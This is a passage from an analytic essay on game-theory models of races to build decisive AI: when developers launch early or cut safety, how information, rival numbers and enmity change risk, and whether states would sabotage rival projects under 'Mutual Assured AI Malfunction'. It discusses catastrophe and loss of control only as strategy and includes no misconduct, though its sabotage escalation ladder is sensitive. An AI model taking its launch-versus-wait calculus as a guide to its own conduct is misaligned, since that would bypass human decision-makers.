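With these values, it is an equilibrium for both firms to develop up to the upper limit. Each firm keeps developing partly to take profits from the other, and those gains cancel out when both do it. The values are only illustrative, but this example shows that perfect observation and complete trust can prevent an endless race but still allow an unsafe one.

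### Learning too late that a rival has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. In the meantime, the firm that stopped falls further behind, and its rival can still cause a disaster. If the average delay is long enough, a firm never gains by stopping alone, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until a disaster happens. Shorter delays remove that equilibrium in their main example, but each firm then wants to be the second to stop. Both may keep racing past the upper limit, by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

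In that example, a firm's progress raises its own profits by 50% a year, its rival's progress cuts them by 25% a year, and a continuing race has a disaster rate of 1 a year. With future profits discounted at 10% a year, the endless race remains possible only if the average delay exceeds 15 years. Such a long delay is tolerable because racing forever is worth only about 1.2 years of current profits, while stopping together is worth 10.

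The 10% discount rate violates the paper's own condition for this example, which requires a rate above 25%. At 30%, the longest tolerable delay falls to five years. A more dangerous technology lengthens that delay, because the race is then worth even less.

### Three zones of trust

Finally, the rival may be what Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy" type, which never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones.

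- **Low trust.** Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are in fact rational.
- **Medium trust.** Racing until disaster is an equilibrium, but so is an immediate joint stop by rational firms. Nobody wants to stop first.
- **High trust.** Stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely to hold out. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance falls quickly as trust grows.

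The boundaries depend on how fast news travels. The next table shows them, calculated from the paper's formulas for the same example with the 30% discount rate.

| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | below 16% | 16% to 82% | above 82% |
| 2 years | below 19% | 19% to 47% | above 47% |
| 1 year | below 25% | 25% to 29% | above 29% |
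| 6 months | below 20% | none | above 20% |
| 1 month | below 13% | none | above 13% |

Getting news sooner can make the outcome worse, though getting it sooner still can make it better. Two firms that each give the other a 22% chance of being rational could stop together if news took two years to arrive. If it took one year, they would race to disaster in every equilibrium, and if it took six months, they would be in the high-trust zone.

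This happens because a firm can respond to a planned joint stop by continuing to race until it has proof that its rival has stopped. When news travels slowly, waiting for proof is dangerous, so the firm stops as agreed. When news travels faster, waiting becomes safe enough to be tempting, and the joint stop collapses. When news travels faster still, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow soon, so the agreement is no longer needed.

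In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a one-year delay, two rational firms that each see a 50% chance that the other is rational race forever with a probability of at most 17%. The launch example requires more trust, since a player will wait only if it sees at least a 55% chance that its rival will wait. A firm that stops in Fudenberg and Koh's model keeps its profits, but a player beaten to a decisive AI has no second chance.

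The results also assume that stopping is permanent. If a firm can resume development, the upper limit no longer holds, because threats to resume can keep both firms racing past it. The same threats could also lead the firms to stop earlier, which Fudenberg and Koh were still studying when they wrote the paper.

They also consider a risk that continues after both firms stop, as it might if the systems already built stayed dangerous. Stopping would then only keep the risk from growing. Firms already facing a severe permanent risk would have less to lose, so they would race for longer.

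## How do the lead, the number of rivals and what each knows change the choice?

The cases so far have mostly involved two equal players. In reality there are more than two developers, they are often months apart, and they keep their best systems private. A lead can make the leader more careful and the player behind more dangerous, and news about a rival can either calm a player or push it into launching.

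### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the first formal model of a race to AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

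Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 4, the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams is four times what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

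Teams in this model never wait. Precautions lower a team's score instead of taking time, so a team that skimps on safety corresponds to a developer that launches early.

Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up must choose a level lower by Δ to overtake, for a payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever es is greater than Δ, so the leader lowers its own safety to Δ/e, where overtaking no longer benefits the runner-up. The runner-up therefore never overtakes, but the possibility makes the leader take more risk. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.8 ahead accepts 20%. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 brings the risk down to 40%, and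 any lead above 0.5 lets the leader be completely safe.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level in proportion to that capability, so weaker teams choose less safety. If teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same level, µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. The table shows the chance of disaster in several cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

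| µ | Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More enmity between teams never lowers the risk, and a larger µ never raises it. The risk is also never higher when teams don't know where they stand than when they do, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. A team that doesn't know its position has to choose one level of safety for every position it might be in, so it can't respond to a close race by dropping its precautions.

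They thought this ignorance was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. This is less true now because anyone can compare released models, although the most advanced unreleased ones stay hidden.

### When the player behind launches first

A developer close to a decisive AI can wait and learn, which those teams cannot. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), includes this option in a model of two states racing for a military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology and may move up a level in each period. At the top level, it can deploy the technology without risk.

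In each period, a state below the top level can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at the middle level can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues, so these deployments are less final than launching a decisive AI. Each state loses 1 in a disaster, and a state that loses the race loses e, which again stands for enmity and is always less than 1.

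Suppose, as in one of the paper's charts, that a state's most powerful version causes a disaster 11% of the time and its cautious version 1%, and that each period the state has a 1% chance of learning enough to move up a level. Suppose also that an attempt at the lower level of power ends the race 14% of the time, through either victory or disaster. The leader, at the middle level, then has a 13% chance of winning with each cautious attempt. The laggard, one level behind, has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster with each attempt. The next table shows what the two states do under the paper's rules.

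| Enmity | Leader | Laggard | Chance that the race ends in disaster | Same, if the laggard has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | waits | waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | deploys cautiously | waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | deploys cautiously | deploys its best | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard deploys a system that is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. If it waits, the leader will almost certainly win, and the laggard expects to lose about 0.9. If its own attempt ends the race, it expects to lose about 0.8, because it has a 3 in 14 chance of winning. With these numbers, the laggard deploys only when enmity is above roughly 0.8. Once it catches up, it can get the same power at a 1% risk, so it becomes as careful as the leader.

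A laggard launches before catching up if it strongly fears losing and is close enough that a reckless attempt might work. If it cares less about losing, or its best system would almost never work, it waits. The danger can rise as a weak rival improves, because a rival that had given up starts to see a chance of winning. It can fall again once the rival draws level. Stafford and colleagues conclude that a close race can be safer than one with a capable but frustrated laggard.

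A leader that expects the laggard to gamble has two reasons to move sooner. It may lose the race, and it may suffer a disaster that the laggard causes. If the most powerful version of its AI is much more likely to end the race than the cautious one, the leader may deploy the powerful version before the laggard can do harm. This is Tan's saviour premium. When a disaster harms only the state that causes it, the second reason disappears, but Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold because each state still fears losing.

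In the running example, the launch rule tells a leader whose system is 80% safe to launch once it sees a 32% chance that a laggard with a 60% safe system will launch within the year. But the laggard expects −6.6 from launching and −4 from being beaten, so it would rather be beaten. It would prefer to launch only if living under a winning rival were a loss of more than about 3.25, or four-fifths of the value of the prize. A leader that assumes its rival is desperate may therefore launch to preempt a launch that the rival would never choose.

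### When safety research makes the race more dangerous

Making a technology safer can also tempt a state to deploy it. In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is low, at 0.3, and a cautious deployment has a 5% chance of disaster. The table shows what happens as research reduces the risk of each state's most powerful version. The middle column comes from the paper, and the last is calculated from the paper's rules.

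| Risk from a state's most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | both wait while one leads, and deploy cautiously if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | the leader deploys cautiously, the laggard waits, and both deploy their best if they draw level | 9% |
| 15% | both deploy their best at once | 16% |

Cutting the risk of the less cautious version from 25% to 15% quadruples the chance of a disaster. Even if research cut that risk to 5%, the same as the cautious version, the race would still end in disaster about 5% of the time, slightly more often than at the start. Stafford and colleagues call this "risk compensation".

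When enmity is higher, the effect is weaker because states are already willing to deploy dangerous systems, so making those systems safer is more likely to help. The paper advises researchers to consider holding back small safety improvements until they add up to a large one, or working on a less powerful version that states might use instead. This advice is hard to apply because researchers would need to know how hostile the states are and how close they are to deploying.

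According to the model, if the laggard is desperate, other countries could make the race safer by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results this way and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Enmity is one of the few factors in the model that never lowers the risk when it increases.

Roussel and colleagues also find that a laggard can race while the leader holds back, a situation they call Subversion. In their model, each state chooses once, and the leader can hurry only by taking on the full risk of racing. The leader in Stafford and colleagues' model has a safer way to hurry, so it often deploys instead of pausing.

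### What each side knows about the other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) tests whether knowledge is as dangerous as Armstrong and colleagues found. It keeps their three settings, in which capabilities are unknown, private or public, but changes how a race ends. In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. The 2024 model adds luck, which matters less the higher a number m, called decisiveness, is. A player whose score is ahead by some gap wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m × gap)), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

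Decisiveness matters most when two players learn that they are exactly level. Each then chooses the safety level at which the gain from cutting corners equals the loss, which is 2/(m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Risk of disaster when two players know they are level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
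| 20 | 88% | 89% |
| without limit | 100% | 100% |

Learning that a rival is close is dangerous because a small sacrifice of safety can then decide the race, and the rival has the same temptation. The temptation is weaker when a player learns that the rival is far behind or far ahead, since cutting corners would probably not change the result. Players who know only their own capability can't rule out a close race, so they keep taking some risk even when the rival is far behind or far ahead.

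Which effect is larger depends on m. In the main example of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the paper, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, it is safer for players to know each other's capabilities. Complete ignorance, in which players don't know even their own capability, remains at least as safe as either public or private information.

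According to the draft, m is likely to be high if developers can reach a transformative AI by training known kinds of system with more computing power, because the developer with the most then has a nearly decisive lead. It is low if success depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. Hiding a developer's progress would therefore reduce the danger in a race to scale up but increase it in a race for new ideas. An unpredictable path to AI is safer in this model than a predictable one, since players gain less by cutting corners when the outcome depends so much on luck.

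Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The more the chance of disaster depends on the loser's safety, the higher it is in all three settings, because losers tend to be the weaker players, who cut more corners. Each player also gains less from its own precautions when some of the danger comes from others.

The launch rule gives another reason why news can either help or harm. Suppose a player thinks its rival is equally likely to be close, with an 86% chance of launching within a year, or far off, with a 10% chance. The player's estimate of the rival's launch rate, h, is the average of the two rates, about 1.05 a year. If the player considers the rival as careful as itself, its threshold for launching is about 1.09, so it waits. If it learns the truth, it launches at once in the half of cases in which the rival is close.

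If it thinks the rival's system is only 60% safe, its threshold is 0.39 and it launches without knowing how close the rival is. Finding out would prevent that launch in the half of cases where the rival is far off. Information about a rival's progress therefore tends to make a launch more likely from a player that would otherwise wait and less likely from one that was about to launch.

Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to slow down together, because each learns too late that the other has stopped. The findings differ because Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues let each player choose its safety only once, so a player that finds its rival close can only cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other over time, so each can respond to the other's restraint with its own. The 2022 draft similarly notes that information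 plays a different role when players can reach agreements and adjust to each other's behaviour.

The two kinds of model also concern different information. A developer can prove that it has stopped training new systems without revealing how good its existing ones are. If a small lead decides the race, proof that a developer has stopped is useful, while a report that the two developers are level may be harmful. Openness is also risky in Stafford and colleagues' account, because rivals can copy what they see. A state that was too weak to gamble may become just capable enough to try, and a leader that expects to lose its secrets has a reason to use its advantage while it lasts.

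### More rivals

With several rivals, the launch rule depends on the chance that any one of them launches first, so their launch rates add up. In the running example, if each rival is as careful as the player and has a 20% chance of launching within the year, the player waits when there are four rivals and launches when there are five. If the rivals' systems are only 60% safe, the player launches with as few as two.

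In the Armstrong model, adding teams never makes the race safer when all capabilities are public or all are unknown. It can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. For example, at µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With public information, the same change raises the risk from 12% to 27%, because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own.

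Stafford and colleagues also find that, at intermediate levels of enmity, a race among three states can be safer with two leaders and one laggard than with either a three-way tie or a single leader.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If a fixed amount of resources is split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed. General AI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe when it arrives.

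In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm expects to gain from reaching general AI first if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, it expects to lose by getting there first but races anyway. In an account of the paper from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out will still suffer any catastrophe, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This is Tan's cancellation effect, which he finds even with only two players. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, however, firms race at an expected loss only when the market is crowded enough, so a merger could in principle stop them from doing so even if no one became more afraid of a catastrophe.

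The effect of extra resources also depends on the critical size. Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings general AI closer. It also raises the chance that general AI ends in catastrophe if the market is above the critical size, but lowers that chance if the market is below it, because firms there can put more into safety as well as speed. Limiting access to computing power, a common proposal, could therefore make general AI less safe in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

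The same model gives a more hopeful result for one firm acting alone than most of the others do. If a firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This depends on the competitors believing the commitment, which is harder when they can't see inside the firm's laboratories. In Abraham and colleagues' payoff table for two countries, by contrast, a country facing a racing rival only loses by slowing down, because the rival's pace doesn't change in response.

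### The most optimistic developer

More developers also make an early launch more likely, even without competition between them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Even if everyone in a group cares only about the common good, the person who most overestimates the value of an action can take it for everyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder may be the one who most overvalued the item.

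In the running example, launching is worth more than doing nothing only if the system is at least 87.5% safe. Suppose that several developers, none of whom fears being beaten, have finished systems that are all 80% safe, so none should launch yet. Each estimates its own system's safety with an independent error, typically about 7.5 percentage points in either direction. Each developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly believing that its system is safe enough to launch.

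| Developers able to launch | Chance that at least one launches by mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The developers are no more reckless in the last row than in the first. If the five developers averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall to about 1%, as long as their errors were independent. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test, the average would be wrong too, though in that case adding developers would not have increased the danger much.

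Each of the five could instead wait for a higher estimate, about 94% rather than 87.5%, to bring the combined chance back down to 16%. The paper's own remedy, the "principle of conformity", discourages people from acting alone when others in the same position have chosen not to.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post that defends acting without society's consent, points out that those who proposed a general rule against acting alone concede that history does not clearly support it. Some people who went ahead alone were right, and the rule would have stopped them too. This objection is weaker for a decisive AI, because nobody can take back a launch, whereas others can usually correct an ordinary mistake.

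Tan calls a result about preemption the "unilateralist's curse", but preemption and the curse need different remedies. A developer that launches to preempt a rival may know that its system is dangerous, and proof that the rival is waiting would stop it. A developer subject to the curse thinks its system is safe and would launch even if every rival had shut down. Only better evidence about its own system, or an obligation to listen to other developers, would stop it.

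The two problems can also make each other worse. Suppose a developer correctly judges its system to be 80% safe. It would wait if everyone else did, and it launches only if it sees more than a 45% chance that somebody else will. With three rivals who might launch by mistake, that chance is 40%, so it waits. With four, the chance is 50%, so it launches a system it knows is not safe enough, because a rival may wrongly judge its own system safe enough to launch.

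## Would a rival attack rather than be beaten?

A player that has fallen behind can launch its own system, wait and hope that the leader holds back, or disable the leader's project before the launch. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), calls the third option a preventive attack. The attacker thinks that fighting now will go better than fighting later, even if it doesn't expect the enemy to strike soon. Mueller includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missiles, and the targets could be data centres, chip factories, power lines, the AI models or the people who build them.

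International relations theorists trace preventive war to promises that nobody can enforce. Suppose two equally strong states share something worth 100. Each would have an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 20. War is therefore worth 30 to each state, so both prefer to keep their 50. Now suppose one state will soon be strong enough to win any war. It can promise to leave the other its 50, but nobody can enforce that promise once it is stronger, and the other state may end up with nothing. The other state therefore does better by fighting now for an expected 30, although both would prefer a lasting split.

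The weaker state would not be tempted to attack if the losses from fighting were large enough. If each state lost 60 by fighting, a war today would be worth −10, and the weaker state would do better to accept whatever the stronger one left it. It would also not be tempted if it could count on keeping more than 30 later. Much of the disagreement about attacks on AI projects is about how large the losses from an attack would be and what the loser of the race would still have.

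### What an attack is worth

In the running example, the player behind expects a payoff of −4 if the leader launches its 80% safe system and 0 if nobody launches. An attack with an even chance of success is therefore worthwhile if the attacker expects to lose less than 2 from the attack itself, including from the risk of war. The table gives the largest acceptable loss in other cases, assuming the leader is otherwise certain to launch.

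| What the player behind expects | D = 20 | D = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's system is 80% safe | 2 | 4 |
| The leader's system is 60% safe | 4 | 8 |
| The leader's system is 80% safe, and losing to a safe winner is as bad as the prize is good | 3.6 | 5.6 |

In every row, a larger catastrophe justifies accepting greater losses from an attack. D cancelled out in Tan's comparison, but it stays in the calculation here because an attack prevents the accident. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore push a distrustful player towards sabotage, even though it does little to stop the same player from launching.

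If a war would be as bad for the attacker as an AI catastrophe, the attacker would accept up to a 10% chance of starting a war in the first row and up to 20% in the second. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game models of the race to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Both conclusions can hold, since the same fear makes both an agreement and an attack better than doing nothing.

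### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this readiness to attack could keep the peace. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They have reason to do so whether or not the bid would succeed, because a state that loses control of its system endangers everyone, and a state that keeps control has everyone else at its mercy.

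Nobody can retaliate against the winner of a race to a decisive AI, so the threat has to work before the launch. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps, starting with spying and then covert sabotage of a system's training. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

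*Superintelligence Strategy* also claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, because a project is easier to sabotage than to protect. No state can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could attack during construction or work through insiders. A state that bids for a monopoly must therefore expect to lose its project before it is finished. This deterrence requires states to recognise the shared danger, but it doesn't require a treaty.

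Hendrycks and colleagues think the arrangement needs maintenance. They want rivals to agree on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They recommend that states build data centres far from cities and promise not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. They intend the standoff to be temporary and to give states a reason to accept such inspections.

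*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, and as probably safer than an arms race. It warns that a country could still build a misaligned system under such threats.

### A line that companies are walking towards

Deterrence is simpler when both sides know which act will bring an attack. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM soon after its publication, and one of them later repeated the criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He sees no obvious threshold at which a state should attack, and doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

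Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the original paper did name a line, which they would draw at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that such a process might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years. They add that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

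The comparison with infrastructure supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument less than they suggest. No company plans to knock out the American power grid, but they say themselves that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. Companies may also approach a recursion gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already in the large part that coding agents now play in AI engineering. A government would then have to decide when the growing share of automated work had become a reason to attack.

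A government considering an attack would also have to know how much of its rival's work was automated. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor observation could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they blame the race itself, which they say would be dangerous without MAIM too. They are right that their proposal doesn't create the danger, but deterrence works only if a state believes it will escape attack by holding back. A government that can't tell restraint from racing can't offer that assurance.

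### Too many targets, or too few?

The RAND critic writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the concentration of the most advanced work, which requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They also write that security at most laboratories is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

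The two sides of this debate are describing different aims for an attack. Spoiling one training run or delaying one company seems feasible, but destroying a country's ability to develop AI would be much harder. Mueller notes that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively. A rival could probably delay the leader, but only some delays would be long enough to change who wins. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a decisive lead is likely, since the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one.

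### Why losing the project may not be punishment enough

Rehman and his co-authors also argue that a state loses essentially as much by halting its programme as by having it destroyed. Suppose a leader could finish a system that is 95% safe, which would be worth 1.8 to launch in the running example. The leader gets 0 if rivals destroy the project first, but it also gets 0 if it never tries, so any chance of finishing the system justifies an attempt.

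The attempt becomes less attractive if the leader would lose more than the project by failing. The table shows the chance of interception needed to deter the leader, for two sizes of extra loss and two sizes of prize.

| Extra loss if rivals intercept the project | Prize of 4 | Prize of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 64% | 97% |
| 5 | 26% | 88% |

Nuclear deterrence can work even when the chance of retaliation is small, because the loss would be enormous. Sabotage is a mild punishment for attempting to win an enormous prize, so it has to succeed nearly every time to deter. Rivals could increase the loss by threatening targets outside the AI industry, but those threats are at the top of the escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest and a bluff is most likely.

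Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Threats tied to the riskiest methods would steer that state towards safer ones, and protecting its project would use up resources it could have spent on research. If it hardened the project anyway, rivals would have clear evidence of its intentions. This argument is more modest than the original one for a stalemate, although they still expect the threat to deter states in practice.

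Rehman and his co-authors call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and the sabotage is self-defence. Whichever description is fairer, the leader may retaliate if it sees the sabotage as coercion.

### When the threat buys time

If both projects are vulnerable, waiting becomes safer for each player. In the running example, a player launches once it thinks its rival is more than 45% likely to launch. Suppose it puts that chance at 70%, but has a 50% chance of disabling the rival's project in time. The chance of being beaten falls to 35%, so the player waits. If the rival's system is only 60% safe, the player would wait only if it could stop about two launches in three. A player that can sabotage its rival has less need to trust the rival's promises. *Against racing to AGI* argues for deterrence over racing for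 a related reason, which is that mutual threats should slow both projects.

The threat of attack deters a launch only under demanding conditions. Each player must see a launch coming early enough to stop it, and neither can be much better protected than the other. The attack must also be a response to something the leader can avoid, such as starting a recursion or preparing to launch, so that the leader can keep its project by stopping short.

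### When the threat hurries the launch

If rivals would attack any finished system, a leader that pauses before launching is exposed for as long as it waits. With a 30% yearly chance of attack, it has a 37% chance of losing the system during the 1.3-year pause that is often best in Bostrom's models. A successful launch would end the threat.

Whether the leader launches early depends on what it expects to happen after an attack. The next table applies the launch rule with an attack in place of the rival's launch. It shows how likely an attack within the year must be for the leader to launch at once, with D = 20 and λ = 0.5.

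| Chance that the leader's system is safe | Value of launching now | If an attack would halt both projects | If the attacker would then launch an equally safe system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.8 | never launches yet | 66% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 86% | 37% |
| 95% | 1.8 | 28% | 19% |

A leader with an 80% safe system would rather lose its project than launch, provided that everyone else stops too. It hurries only if the attacker would go on to launch. An attack is then as bad for the leader as the rival's launch, because it leads to one. As under the original rule, the safer the system, the smaller the threat needed to make the leader launch, but the launch is also less dangerous by then.

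Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would gladly give up a rook for the opponent's queen. If each side wrecks the other's AI industry, the laggard loses the less valuable one, so the threat of retaliation in kind may not deter it from attacking. The threat could still make the leader more patient, because a leader that can destroy the attacker's project in return has less reason to launch first.

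A leader can also try to hide or protect its project. Protection makes a pause safer for the leader, but it takes away the rival's easiest way of stopping a launch. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and be dangerously unstable. Secrecy is also dangerous, because a rival that can no longer see a project may attack on suspicion.

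Mueller describes the same conflict between protecting an AI industry from attack and leaving it exposed to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, but Mueller notes that placing targets near civilians can make a threat to retaliate more believable. Building far from cities may therefore make an attack more likely.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry better able to survive attacks and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A resilient leader could pause with less fear of losing its system. But its rival would have more reason to fear a launch it couldn't stop, so the benefit of resilience depends on the leader using its security to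 wait.

### Would a government believe it enough to attack?

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that states would go to war over AI as things stand. They argue that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme, and that striking the data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it saw clearly that a rival's systems were improving themselves at great speed. A race could also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

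Belief in AI's power therefore matters as much as its actual power. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that would make preventive war more or less likely as general AI approaches. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from their study that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He warns that advisers who explain to governments how much AI could change the world may also give leaders a reason to attack. Staying silent is also risky. Rendall and colleagues point out that the complacency that makes preventive war less likely also leads states to underestimate the risk of losing control.

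Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of general AI to an insecure rival. He concedes that companies and individuals seeking investment have a louder voice than the government and strong incentives to oversell it.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in another chapter of the same collection that the fear is exaggerated. He doesn't expect general AI to let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because submarines, mobile launchers and decoys make success too uncertain. He doesn't expect it to provide a perfect defence either, and an enemy facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle bombs in by other routes. If he is right, a nuclear state that lost the race would keep its territory and government, and so have much less reason to attack. A government that disagreed with him might still attack, and it would be harder to reassure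 about a superintelligence, because nobody can test a superintelligence's abilities in advance.

The contributors also disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before general AI arrives, when states may misjudge each other. She therefore thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous, and warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. On either account, news of rapid progress is most dangerous when rivals can see that something has changed but not how much.

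The side that is behind may also have a better option than attacking. Mueller suggests that China could be willing to let the Americans reach general AI first, steal or copy what they learn, and use it more effectively. China's leaders might doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. If a government had that plan, an attack would destroy the research it hoped to copy.

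## Is coming second as bad as the argument assumes?

In his case for an early launch, Tan puts the loser's share, S, at about zero, because he expects the winner to dominate the loser militarily, politically and economically. A government that planned to let its rival win and then copy the result would be betting that the loser keeps something. If S is higher than Tan assumes, the pressure to launch early is weaker than he thinks.

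### How the loser's share changes the launch

The table adds S to the launch rule and shows how likely a rival's launch within the year must be before a player launches. It keeps the running example (V = 4, D = 20, I = 1, λ = 0.5) and assumes the player's own system is 80% safe. In the first row, losing to a safe rival is as bad as winning is good, which is roughly what people fear when they talk of subjugation.

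| What the loser gets after a safe launch | Rival equally safe | Rival only 60% safe |
|---|---|---|
| A loss as large as the prize | 36% | 24% |
| Nothing | 66% | 32% |
| 10% of the prize | 78% | 34% |
| 20% | 92% | 37% |
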